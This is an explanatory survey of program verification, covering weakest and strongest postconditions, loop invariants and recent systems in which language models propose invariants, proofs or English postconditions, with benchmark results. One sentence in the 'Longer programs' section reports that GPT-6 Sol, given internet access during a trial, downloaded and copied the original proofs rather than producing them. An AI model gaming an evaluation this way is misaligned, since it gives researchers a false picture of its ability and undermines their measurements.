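Building this set in rounds doesn't produce all of it. The first round gives 0, the second gives 0 and 1, and after n rounds we have the numbers from 0 to n − 1. For −1 to be included, every natural number must already be in the set, because the program could choose any of them, and no round contains them all. Combining all the finite rounds gives all the natural numbers, but still none of the negative ones.

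We can continue after the limit by putting the combined set through the right-hand side of the equation once more. The combined set contains every natural number, so this round adds every negative number, and after that nothing changes. Mathematicians use ω for the point just after all the finite rounds, so this loop needs ω + 1 rounds. Counting past ω is called *transfinite* iteration. The definition of wp as a least solution doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it still gives the right answer here.

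The same thing happens with termination measures. Suppose a whole-number measure had the value m at x = −1. The first pass could set x to m, leaving m more passes. The measure has to fall by at least 1 on each, so it must be at least m when they begin. But the first pass must already have lowered it below m, so no such measure exists. We can solve this by setting the measure to ω, which is larger than every natural number, when x is negative, and to x otherwise. The first pass then lowers the measure from ω to a natural number, which can fall only finitely many times.

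Some programs need to go further:

`while x > 0 or y > 0 do if y > 0 then y := y − 1 else (x := x − 1; y := any natural number)`

This program also always finishes if x and y start as natural numbers. Each time y reaches 0, x falls by 1 and y starts again from an arbitrary number. A start with x = 1 and y = 0 lies just beyond the first limit, one with x = 2 and y = 0 lies just beyond the second, and so on. Krzysztof Apt and Gordon Plotkin showed in 1986 that programs with this kind of choice together need every transfinite number that an algorithm can describe.

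The problem does not arise if the program has only finitely many options at each step. If every run from some starting state finishes, there is then a limit on how long those runs can be, and some finite round includes that state. In Zhang and Kaminski's language, the only choice is between two branches, so this always applies. Tossing a coin until the first tail and adding 1 to x for each head is not equivalent to choosing any natural number, because the coin might come up heads forever.

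On a real machine, "any natural number" might mean any 63-bit number, and about 2⁶³ passes would be enough. Unlimited choice mostly comes from how people model programs. One example is a program that retries a network request until it succeeds, if we assume the network will eventually recover but set no limit on how long that takes. A verifier makes the same kind of choice when it gives a variable an arbitrary value from the unbounded integers.

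Only Dijkstra's wp has this problem. For sp, suppose we start from x = −1. The first round gives −1, the second adds every natural number, and the third changes nothing, so the loop's strongest postcondition is x = 0. In general, a run that reaches a state does so after finitely many passes, so the union of the finite rounds includes that state. The same reasoning works for slp, where a state is left out only if some finite run reaches it from outside P, and for wlp, where a starting state is left out only if some finite run from it ends in a state that violates the postcondition. Zhang and Kaminski's "can finish" version of wp is also unaffected. It includes every negative number by the second round, because the program could choose 0.

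### The strongest condition in a restricted language

If we can't get the exact strongest postcondition, we can look for the strongest one that a given language can express. *LOUD* (Park, Peng and D'Antoni, 2025) does this with a language that the user chooses. It looks for properties that are true of everything the program can do and for which the language has no stronger true property. For a program that reverses a list, "the output is no longer than the input" is true, but "the output is as long as the input" is also true and is stronger, so LOUD would keep the second.

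Their main example is a hash function, which turns an input x into y, the remainder of a·x on division by M. The user allows comparisons between 0, a, y, M and −M, statements about whether M is prime, and combinations of up to six of these joined by "or". Park and colleagues' tool returns five properties:

- y ≥ 0
- y < M
- if a = 0, then y = 0
- if a = M, then y = 0
- if a = −M, then y = 0

The last three show that some choices of a would make the hash function useless, but the list doesn't show that y can take every value from 0 to M − 1. To show that, LOUD also looks for the weakest conditions that guarantee a result is possible. One of these conditions covers the case where M is prime and a is a suitable non-zero number, in which every value of y can occur.

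To find these properties, the tool proposes one that fits the examples it has collected, then looks for a program behavior that violates it. If it finds one, it adds that behavior to the examples and tries again. If it doesn't, it looks for a stronger property that still fits. The same method can produce the strongest postconditions and weakest liberal preconditions that the language can express.

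Limiting the size of the properties matters because a richer language may have no strongest one. For the doubling program, suppose we look for the strongest condition on x that uses only addition and comparison. The language can't define the powers of two exactly, so any condition that allows all of them also allows some other number. Adding "and x is not that number" gives a stronger condition, and we can repeat this forever, so no condition is the strongest.

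The strongest property in a language may also be too weak to be useful. Suppose we use LOUD on the first multiplying loop, with a language that has comparisons but no multiplication. It could find that r1 = 0 if x = 0, and that r1 = x if y = 1, but no list of such facts will prove that r1 = r2 at the end. If the user adds x·y to the language, it can express r1 = x·y, and the proof succeeds. Someone therefore has to guess what kind of fact the proof will need.

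In some restricted languages, an algorithm can decide whether a solution exists. Hetzl and Kloibhofer give a simpler proof of this for one class of problems about linear equations, where the solution must also consist of linear equations. Such a solution can include r = 2i + 1, but not the adding loop's s = i(i + 1)/2, which multiplies i by itself.

Restricting the language doesn't remove the difficulty with unbounded loops. Park and colleagues' tool gives reliable results only when the inputs, the recursion and the number of passes are all bounded. Suppose we apply it to the adding loop with a limit of eight passes, and the language includes the number 36. The tool could report s ≤ 36, which is true for every n up to 8 but false for n = 9, where the total is 45.

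## Loop invariants proposed by language models

The proof for the adding loop needed the invariant "s = i(i + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n", which none of the rules produced. Researchers have been trying to automate the search for invariants since the 1970s, mostly with mechanical methods that look for invariants of one particular form. In the newer approach, a language model proposes an invariant and a verifier checks it.

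### Abstract interpretation and widening

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced *abstract interpretation*, which runs the forward calculation on a coarse description of the states instead of the exact set. The simplest description records a range of values for each variable but no relations between variables.

For the adding loop, the ranges at the loop's test grow like this:

| Passes allowed | i | s |
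|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |

The upper bounds never stop growing, so this calculation would run forever too. *Widening* forces it to stop: the tool replaces any bound that has changed since the last round with infinity and keeps the others. Here that leaves i ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0. Another pass from these ranges gives i ≥ 1 and s ≥ 1, which lie inside them, so the tool has found an invariant and can stop.

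This invariant holds for every n, and finding it took no ingenuity. It is strong enough to prove that s is never negative, but it is even weaker than "s ≥ i", which failed the exit check, so it can't prove the goal s = n(n + 1)/2. Widening has far overshot the least fixed point.

In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs published a more precise method, which tracks linear inequalities between variables. It can find i ≤ n and s ≥ i, but not s = i(i + 1)/2, which isn't linear. As with LOUD, somebody has to choose in advance what kind of fact to track.

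### Guess and check

A language model can propose more than one kind of fact. The adding loop is especially easy for it because the loop's invariant is in so many textbooks and papers. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) prints the loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and gives the same equation as its invariant.

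The verifier rejects a loop invariant proposed by a language model unless it holds on entry, survives every pass and implies the goal on exit, so nobody has to trust the model's guess. A model that is usually wrong wastes time but cannot make a false claim pass, provided that the verifier is sound and the model can't change anything else, such as the specification.

The first evaluation of language models on this task, in 2023, had no such check and instead compared their guesses with the output of Daikon, a tool that runs a program and reports whatever stayed true during those runs. What Daikon reports may not hold in other runs. The comparison could also reject a correct answer because it was written differently, such as a > 0 where Daikon had a ≥ 1.

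### Quokka

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, used a verifier instead. They gave a model a C program, a claim to prove about it, and a list of the program's loops. The model had to reply with one condition and the loop it belonged to. UAutomizer, a leading verifier that can also find invariants by itself, then worked on two questions in parallel:

1. Is the condition true whenever a run reaches that loop?
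2. Does the claim hold if we ignore every run that violates the condition?

In one example, the claim to prove is x ≠ 700, and the model proposes the invariant that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The claim follows because 700 is a multiple of 7. The condition x > 0 is also true, but it doesn't rule out 700.

If both answers are yes, the claim is proved. If a model proposes "false" to pass the check, the answer to question 2 is yes, because no runs are left to violate the claim, but the answer to question 1 is no if any run reaches the loop. A "no" to question 2 refutes the claim even if the guess was wrong, since ignoring some runs can't create one that violates the claim. A "no" to question 1 with a "yes" to question 2 is inconclusive.

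Question 1 is less strict than the preservation check. For example, UAutomizer could accept "s ≠ 4" for the adding loop if it found a stronger invariant on its own.

The benchmark contains 866 C programs with loops, averaging 52 lines, from the software verification competition SV-COMP. Wei and colleagues tested nine models, including these three:

| Model | Invariants confirmed | Programs solved in 60 seconds | Solved only with the model's help |
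|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 321 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 659 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 681 | 21 |

With GPT-5.2's guesses, UAutomizer solved 79% of the programs within a minute, but it could have solved all but 21 of those in the same time without them. With a limit of 500 seconds, only one program needed the model's help. Wei and colleagues concluded that models struggle with the hardest problems. Their choice of programs is probably another reason so few needed help, because they wanted to measure speed and so concentrated on programs that UAutomizer could solve by itself.

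A better test of whether guesses lead to new proofs is a set of 47 programs that the developers of LEMUR, an earlier tool, chose because UAutomizer could not solve them in ten minutes. With GPT-5.2's guesses, UAutomizer solved 24 of them within 250 seconds.

Most of the guesses that failed to speed up a proof were never refuted. Of GPT-5.2's 546 such failures, UAutomizer refuted the guess in 56 and ran out of time on at least one question in the other 490. Wei and colleagues read 50 timeouts from their experiments. In 23, the model had repeated the claim to be proved, exactly or nearly. Nine guesses were trivial, such as simple bounds, seven were wrong, and five were strong invariants on which the verifier still timed out. In the remaining six, the claim itself was false.

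One of the repeated claims, y² − 2x + y = 0, comes from a version of the adding loop that makes at most ten passes. The model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model failed to find a simpler intermediate step, but its guess was fine and the problem was in the solving. The claim is already an invariant, because each pass leaves y² − 2x + y unchanged, so no intermediate step is necessary. Unrolling the loop ten times would also prove it.

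### Training small models on better invariants

UAutomizer's invariants are an obvious source of training data because it has already proved them correct, but they can be almost unreadable. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows one that is 3,084 characters long and tests whether small models learn more from tidier versions.

Their main example is

`x := 0; y := 100; while y > 0 do (x := x + 3; y := y − 5)`

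with the goal x > y. UAutomizer's invariant lists 21 cases, such as "21 ≤ y and 45 ≤ x". The loop test also sees exactly 21 states, so this is not much better than writing out the whole run. A language model replaced the list with 5x + 3y = 300.

The invariant 5x + 3y = 300 holds on entry, since 5·0 + 3·100 = 300. Each pass adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, y ≤ 0, so 5x ≥ 300 and x ≥ 60, which is greater than y. With this invariant, verification took about half as long.

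Michael Karr's 1976 method, which looks for linear equations between variables, can find this equation without a language model. The first two states, (0, 100) and (3, 95), already determine it. A language model's advantage is that it can also try invariants that aren't linear equations.

Pinto and colleagues first used a mechanical process to remove redundant brackets and conditions that are always true from the raw invariants. A language model then proposed four simpler versions of each long one. Simplification can change the meaning, so UAutomizer checked every version again, and the team kept only those that were correct and sufficient for the goal. This produced 7,284 examples, which they used to train models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

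The test set had 123 hard cases, on which UAutomizer alone needed more than 15 seconds. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct invariants | Proofs sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 44.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 14.9% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 45.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 72.4% | 37.1% |

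Training on the raw invariants worked much less well and even made some models worse at writing valid conditions. For Mistral-7B, the share of usable answers fell from 94% to 69%.

A trained 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 on average verification time, at about 163 seconds per case, compared with 193 for UAutomizer alone. UAutomizer also ran unaided alongside each guess, and the faster result counted, so a bad guess caused no delay. Pinto and colleagues conclude that data quality, and not just model size, is a key bottleneck. But GPT-5.2 still produced far more correct invariants, 72% against 43%. The average time depends heavily on a few very slow cases, and the small model's average varied by about 8 seconds between runs. Of the 20 cases that UAutomizer could not finish, the small model and GPT-5.2 each resolved about three per run.

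### Proofs of whole programs

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model has to write the whole proof, not just the invariant, but wrong attempts are equally harmless. Lean programs usually use recursion instead of loops, in which case the invariant is a *lemma*, an intermediate theorem, which the model proves by induction.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split a goal into lemmas and then prove each lemma. The system kept a split only if Lean confirmed that the lemmas together imply the goal and random testing refuted none of them. On VERINA, a set of 189 introductory exercises, having GPT-5.2 Pro split the goals first raised the share that Gemini 3 Flash proved from 19.6% to 54.4%.

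In March 2026 the trained system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks: 68.8% of VERINA, 62.3% of the 77 classical algorithms in AlgoVeri, and 54.0% of the 161 problems in CLEVER. The best of the other systems tested proved 23.8%, though it used a less extensive search. The CLEVER figure is hard to interpret because *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the problems.

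Eight months later these rates were out of date. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with no special training for the task, repeated attempts with Lean's feedback. The model proved 188 of the 189 VERINA tasks and refuted the last, whose specification lacked a necessary precondition. It also solved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks, writing the programs as well as the proofs. VERINA tasks cost an average of 6 cents each and AlgoVeri tasks 9 cents.

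Results for Rust programs have changed just as quickly. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, has 1,007 competition problems with specifications for the Rust verifier Verus. The best model at the time proved 13.95% of them at the first attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007. The team used a verifier that translates Rust into Lean and is made by their employer, Asymptotic. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

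These two VeriContest figures differ in model, proof language and number of attempts. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 with Verus on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the model the verifier's errors and letting it try again. The published Verus proofs may also have been in its training data, whereas no Lean versions existed.

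One VeriContest program reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from `cur` to `res`. Starting from 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The main part of Opus's invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the expected answer. Cook's completeness proof uses an invariant of the same form. Such an invariant was easy to state here because the specification already defined reversal step by step, starting from any pair.

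| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 68.8%, March 2026 (Li and colleagues) | 99.5%, November 2026 (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| AlgoVeri | 62.3%, March 2026, programs supplied (Li and colleagues) | 100%, November 2026, programs written too (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| VeriContest | 13.95%, May 2026, one attempt in Verus | 100%, October 2026, repeated attempts in Lean (Serbanuta and colleagues) |

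### Arrays, nested loops and timeouts

Many loops need an invariant about a whole array. Suppose a loop sets m to the largest element of an array a, checking one element on each pass. Its invariant must include "for every k from 0 to i − 1, a[k] ≤ m". Quokka could not accept this invariant, because it requires invariants to be C expressions and C has no operator for "for every". Dafny and Verus do have one, but the solver must choose which values of k to try, and it may spend all its time on useless ones.

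Pointers cause a different problem because two of them may point to the same memory location, so a write through one can break an invariant about the other. In C, the invariant has to state that the pointers point to different locations. Rust's ownership rules prevent this problem in ordinary code, which is why Asymptotic's tool can translate Rust into Lean functions that don't have to track memory.

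With nested loops, each loop needs an invariant, and the inner invariant must also preserve whatever the outer one relies on. Quokka has the language model propose only one invariant per program and leaves UAutomizer to find the rest.

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) show that models can complete such proofs under human supervision. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 verified 37 complex algorithms this way, mostly on graphs. This number counts only successes, so it doesn't give a success rate.

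The method tests each invariant before anyone tries to prove it. The tester takes a state from a real run, changes it slightly while keeping the invariant true, and runs the loop body. For "s ≠ 4" in the adding loop, it could change the real state i = 2, s = 3 to i = 0, s = 3, where the preservation check fails. The test takes a fraction of a second, while a solver might time out without indicating why.

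The hardest of the 37 was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a network stays connected after any two nodes are removed. One of its invariants needed many revisions before it was both true and inductive. The final file has 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm.

Even with the right invariants, the solver often timed out because it had to consider too many facts at once. The remedy was to hide most definitions and reveal each one only inside the lemmas that needed it. For another graph algorithm, Lengauer–Tarjan, this removed all 36 remaining timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%. But in seven cases that no such technique could fix, the statement being proved was false.

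### Longer programs

Most of the benchmarks use short programs. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), programs in two earlier Dafny benchmarks averaged 19 lines. Real systems have thousands of lines, and their proofs need many lemmas that build on one another and that someone has to come up with first.

Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *SeVerus*, measured how much models depend on being given lemmas. On VeruSAGE-Bench, a set of 849 proof tasks from systems software, success rates had risen from just over 80% to 93.9%, but each task came with the lemmas it needed. Silva and colleagues took six verified Rust projects and removed the lemmas step by step, until the model had only the code and its specification.

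GPT-6 Sol completed the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets, with a budget of $5 per attempt. The eight targets it failed each had at least 86 levels. Because long targets contain most of the levels, it could reliably solve only 35% of all levels. In one project, a large group of levels depended on the same three inductive lemmas about Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, failed some of these levels, and each time it had proved everything except those three lemmas.

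*Vero* (August 2026) found a similar weakness. The best system completed 27 of 43 whole repositories in Lean, writing both code and proofs. It passed over 80% of the individual specifications but failed to discover the invariants that different parts of a repository shared.

There is some reason to expect progress here too. GPT-6 Sol restated only 11% of the lemmas that Silva and colleagues had removed, so it was mostly not reciting proofs from memory. In a trial run with internet access, it downloaded and copied the originals, so they discarded those results and cut the connection. Newer models also get further. On the longest target from NRKernel, which concerns an operating system's memory tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only level 7 of 214, while GPT-6 Sol reached level 64. The longest target of all comes from Anvil, a project that verifies programs for managing computer clusters. Its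 original proof used 655 lemmas, and no model got past level 27 of 894.

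## Postconditions written in English by language models

The systems in the last section start from a formal specification, and a verifier checks whatever the model proposes. Most AI-written code has no formal specification, only a prompt, a bug report or a few pages of documentation in English. Two recent systems therefore state conditions in English. They work forwards through a program, as the strongest postcondition calculus does, but a language model writes each condition and then judges whether the code meets the requirement. HoarePrompt does this for short programs, and FM-Agent for systems of up to 143,000 lines.

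### Natural strongest postconditions

Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *HoarePrompt*, introduce the "natural Hoare triple", whose conditions are ordinary sentences. Their first example is

{x is a full name} `x = x.split()[0]` {x is a first name}

Suppose some code keeps only the first word of x, a user's full name. The formal postcondition, that x is now the first word of its old value, is exact, but the reader has to work out what that word is for. A language model might instead write "x is now the user's first name", which is easier to compare with a requirement such as "greet users by their first name" but is not always true. For "Mao Zedong", the code keeps "Mao", which is the family name.

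A *natural strongest postcondition* is a language model's description of what must be true after a piece of code runs, given what was true before. Ideally it would describe exactly the states in the strongest postcondition (sp). The model may produce a different description each time it is run.

HoarePrompt works in three stages:

1. The model reads the requirement and writes a precondition. For a function that returns the Nth Fibonacci number, this is "num is a non-negative integer".
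2. The model goes through the program from top to bottom. The postcondition of each piece of code becomes the precondition of the next.
3. HoarePrompt adds the main conditions to the code as comments and asks the model whether the program meets the requirement.

At a branch, the model adds the test to the precondition of one side and its negation to the precondition of the other. It then writes a postcondition for each side and merges the two postconditions. For example, one program has the precondition "xs is a list of integers" and immediately returns if the list is empty. Only runs with a non-empty list continue, so the next condition is "xs is a list of integers, and xs is not empty".

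HoarePrompt treats exceptions more cautiously. An error can interrupt a block of code at any point, so HoarePrompt assumes only that "variables may take arbitrary values" when the error-handling code starts. This is the English version of the condition "true", which always holds but discards all earlier information about the variables.

### Three passes and a generalisation

For a loop, HoarePrompt has the model describe the state after each of the first three passes. It then shows the model these descriptions and asks for the postcondition of the whole loop.

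In one example, a loop finds the smallest difference between the first number in a list and any other. For the list 10, 3, 4, the result is 6. When Bouras and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B for the postcondition directly, it wrote that the loop finds the smallest difference between neighbouring numbers, which would be 1 for this list. It made the same mistake after describing one pass of the loop, but gave the correct postcondition after describing three.

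Bouras and colleagues call this "few-shot-driven k-induction", after the proof method *k-induction*. With k = 3, a k-induction proof shows that a property holds for the first three passes, and that whenever it holds for three passes in a row, it also holds for the next. The second part extends the property to every later pass. HoarePrompt replaces that part with the model's unchecked generalisation.

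Three examples can't establish a general rule. After the first three passes of the adding loop, s is 1, 3 and 6, so "s is less than 10" fits every example, but the fourth pass makes s equal to 10. Real k-induction would reject the claim, because three values in a row satisfy it and the next violates it. Similarly, a loop that writes one item per pass into an array with three slots works for three passes and overruns the array on the fourth.

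### The maximum-product program

Bouras and colleagues' main example is a program that should find the largest product of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. It stores the largest product so far in `best_so_far`. One line has the wrong indentation, which in Python places it after the loop instead of inside it, so the program updates `best_so_far` only once. For the list 1, 5, 0 the answer should be 5, but by the end of the loop the program is computing the products of runs that end in 0, which are all 0, and it has never recorded the 5.

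The team asked three models whether this program was correct, running each of six prompts ten times. The table shows how often the models detected the bug.

| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| code alone | 0% | 15% | 35% |
| code with state descriptions | 11.7% | 85% | 85% |

The gain depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. These figures are for a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, the largest model went from 51.7% to 70%.

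The descriptions probably help because the model has to write down what `best_so_far` holds after the loop. But one faulty program can't show that a method works, because a prompt that made the model call every program faulty would also score 100% here.

### Results on contest programs

For a fairer test, Bouras and colleagues collected CoCoClaNeL, a set of 645 programs that people submitted to Codeforces programming contests in the first half of 2024, along with the problem statements. Codeforces's tests had rejected 322 of the programs. Many of these are nearly right, because the team looked for submissions that came just before a correct one or failed only one test.

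The score is the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which compares a method's verdicts with the true ones. It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of correct programs the method accepts and FN the number of correct programs it rejects. Let FP be the number of incorrect programs it accepts and TN the number of incorrect programs it rejects. The coefficient is

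(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

With its largest model, HoarePrompt accepts roughly 67% of correct programs and 41% of incorrect ones. For 100 programs of each kind, those rates give a Matthews correlation coefficient of (67 × 59 − 41 × 33) / √(108 × 100 × 100 × 92), or about 0.26.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain question | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.169 |
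| "think step by step" | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.193 |
| tests written by the model | 0.109 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| HoarePrompt, each loop described in one go | 0.119 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| HoarePrompt, three passes described first | 0.159 | 0.231 | 0.259 |

Averaged over the three models, HoarePrompt's coefficient was 62% higher than that of step-by-step prompting and 93% higher than that of model-written tests. Describing three passes first raised the coefficient by 28%. The coefficients were still small, averaging 0.13 for step-by-step prompting and 0.22 for HoarePrompt. HoarePrompt accepted 41% of faulty programs, so its approval doesn't establish that a program is safe to install.

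The model-written tests rejected about 95% of the correct programs because the model often got the expected output wrong.

HoarePrompt used 196 to 237 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on the 645 programs, about 62 times as many as step-by-step prompting. Describing each loop in one go reduced token use by 87%.

### Newer models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, rebuilt HoarePrompt for C and ran it on 557 contest programs. Using GPT-5.5 and without describing separate passes, the rebuilt version had a coefficient of 0.81. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones.

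The loop method had helped the older models, but it made all three newer ones worse. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.81 to 0.41, DeepSeek-v4-pro's from 0.52 to 0.26, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.41 to 0.38. Perhaps these models can already summarise most loops, and the extra descriptions only give them more chances to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't ask GPT-5.5 to judge the same programs directly, so we can't tell how much of the 0.81 is due to HoarePrompt.

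The HoarePrompt paper compares its method with having the models write formal specifications for a verifier to check. The best version of that alternative accepted only 33% of the correct programs. Many of the specifications had syntax errors or were too hard to prove automatically, whereas an English condition always leads to some verdict.

Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, compared HoarePrompt directly with step-by-step prompting on three newer open models, running HoarePrompt without separate passes. HoarePrompt did better with two of the three models on CoCoClaNeL, but worse with all three on AI-written solutions to LiveCodeBench problems. On the LiveCodeBench solutions, one model's coefficients were almost equal, at 0.605 with HoarePrompt and 0.612 without it, but the other two models' coefficients were about 0.36 with it and 0.46 without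 it. Tambon and Papadakis suggest that on simpler tasks the added logic just complicates the model's reasoning.

In one example, HoarePrompt kept rejecting a correct program. The program counts pairs of neighbouring letters that are equal or adjacent in the alphabet, skipping ahead after each pair so that no two pairs overlap. For "aaa" it returns 1. The model ignored the skipping and described the result as the length of the longest run of such letters, which would be 3.

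The verdicts also varied between runs. Of the CoCoClaNeL programs judged correct in at least one of three runs, only 28% to 31%, depending on the model, were in fact correct and judged correct in all three.

Tambon and Papadakis had more success with a method that runs the code on several inputs and asks the model whether each output fits the requirement, without showing it the code. The method beat HoarePrompt in all six comparisons, with a threshold they chose from the results.

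*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) keeps the conditions but has the model write them as assertions that a computer can run. A false assertion then fails at a particular line on a particular input, which can't happen with an English condition such as "x is a first name". The gain in accuracy was small, though. With scores on correct and incorrect programs weighted equally, the new method reached 65%, 68% and 73% with three models, compared with 64%, 68% and 73% for HoarePrompt.

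### The formal rules in the HoarePrompt paper

Bouras and colleagues give formal rules for sp in their background section, and several appear to be wrong. Their assignment rule is the backward rule used forwards, so if x is 5 before `x := x + 1`, the rule gives x = 4 afterwards instead of x = 6. Their sequence rule applies the second statement before the first.

Their rule for `if b then C1 else C2` checks b after the branch has run instead of before. If `if x = 5 then x := x + 1` again starts from x = 5, every run ends with x = 6. But even with the right rule for assignment, the branch rule as printed gives "x = 6 and x = 5, or x = 5 and x ≠ 5", which is false in every state. Since "false" implies everything, a verifier that used this rule could prove any claim about the program.

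The errors don't affect the experiments, because HoarePrompt never applies these formulas. Instead, it prompts the model for what is true after a statement such as `x := x + 1`. It processes statements in program order and adds a branch's test to the precondition before the branch runs, as the correct rules require. The errors would matter if somebody used the formulas to produce training data for a model. Bouras and colleagues suggest this as an ideal but did not do it.

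### Specifications from callers

HoarePrompt needs a requirement for the program it checks. In a system with thousands of functions, the requirement usually describes the whole system, and nobody has written down what each function should do. A language model could infer this from the code, but then it may describe any bug as intended behaviour.

FM-Agent avoids this problem by looking at a function's *callers*, the other functions that use it. Ding and colleagues reason that a caller's code shows what its author expected of the function. The values the caller passes suggest a precondition, and what it does with the result suggests a postcondition.

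FM-Agent starts with the system's entry points and works down through the functions they call, so it has usually specified all of a function's callers before it reaches the function. It handles mutually recursive functions together. For each function, the model combines the callers' expectations with the function's code and background documents such as the C standard. Entry points have no callers, so their specifications depend on the code and documents alone.

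If a function has several callers, Ding and colleagues' basic rule is to join the preconditions with "or" and the postconditions with "and". Suppose one caller passes only positive numbers and expects x back, and another passes only negative numbers and expects −x. A function that returns the absolute value of x serves both, but the rule, taken literally, requires the result to equal both x and −x, which is impossible unless x is 0. The specification should instead require x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones. Ding and colleagues say that their rule only illustrates the idea, and that the model merges the conditions in words and can resolve such conflicts. If it doesn't, FM-Agent may report a bug in correct code.

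A worse problem arises when the callers share the function's mistake. If the same AI system wrote the function and its callers, it may have misunderstood the task in all of them, and the specification will then contain the same misunderstanding.

### The missing keyword

One of the bugs FM-Agent found is in Anthropic's AI-written C compiler. A function called `from_keyword` decides whether a word in a C program is a keyword, such as `while` or `return`. To save time, it first checks whether the word begins with one of 16 permitted characters. If not, it returns "None", meaning that the word is not a keyword. The C23 standard made `nullptr` a keyword, but n is not among the 16 characters, so the function wrongly returns "None" for it.

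When Ding and colleagues had a model infer the specification from this function alone, it copied the mistake into the specification. It wrote that the function returns None if the word doesn't begin with one of the 16 permitted characters. The code does that, so even a perfect check against this specification would not find the mistake.

The specification that FM-Agent derived from the callers says that the function recognises the keywords of every C standard from C89 to C23 and returns None for all other words. Working forwards through the quick rejection then gives:

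- At the start, s is a non-empty string.
- After the function reads the first character, `first` is the first character of s.
- Inside the rejection branch, `first` is also not one of the 16 characters.
- At the return, the result is None and s does not begin with one of the 16.

The code is correct only if the last condition implies that s is not a keyword. It doesn't, because s could be `nullptr`, so FM-Agent reports a possible bug at this return statement.

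It then has the model write a test for the whole compiler instead of this one function. The test is a short C program containing the line `int* ptr_a = nullptr;`. The chain of calls from the compiler's entry point to `from_keyword` has seven functions, and the model has to find an input that gets through all of them.

### Carrying conditions through longer code

Ding and colleagues base their method on the observation that language models are good at predicting the results of short pieces of code. They gave Claude Code three random inputs for each function in VerusBench, a benchmark in which most functions contain loops, and it correctly predicted 438 of 444 results (98.6%).

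This support is weaker than it looks, because predicting the result for one input is easier than describing the results for all inputs. Errors also accumulate, so a model that describes each block of code correctly 98.6% of the time, independently of the others, gets 50 blocks in a row right only about half the time. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) also cites earlier evaluations in which models were unreliable at simulating repeated steps.

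FM-Agent reduces the number of steps by working on blocks of code instead of single statements. According to its documentation, a block has at least 40 lines by default. The four systems that Ding and colleagues tested average about 32 lines per function. With that setting, the model describes a typical function in one step, and little forward calculation remains.

For a loop, FM-Agent has the model guess the postcondition first and then look for an invariant that proves it. For the adding loop, the guess might be s = n(n + 1)/2. If the model can't find such an invariant, it discards the guess and tries another. Ding and colleagues chose this order because they found postconditions easier to generate. A postcondition only has to hold once, after the loop, while an invariant has to hold before and after every pass.

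Looking for an invariant is more careful than relying on three examples, as HoarePrompt does. But the language model usually does the entry, preservation and exit checks itself, so it can accept a wrong invariant. FM-Agent can also translate a precise condition into a formula and give it to an SMT solver. If the translation needs an undefined term, it treats the condition as too vague and leaves it in English.

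### 522 bugs

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four systems that AI agents had written.

| System | Kind | Lines | Functions | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor | machine-learning library | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS | operating system | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP | database engine | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |
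| Total | | 277,000 | 8,549 | 522 |

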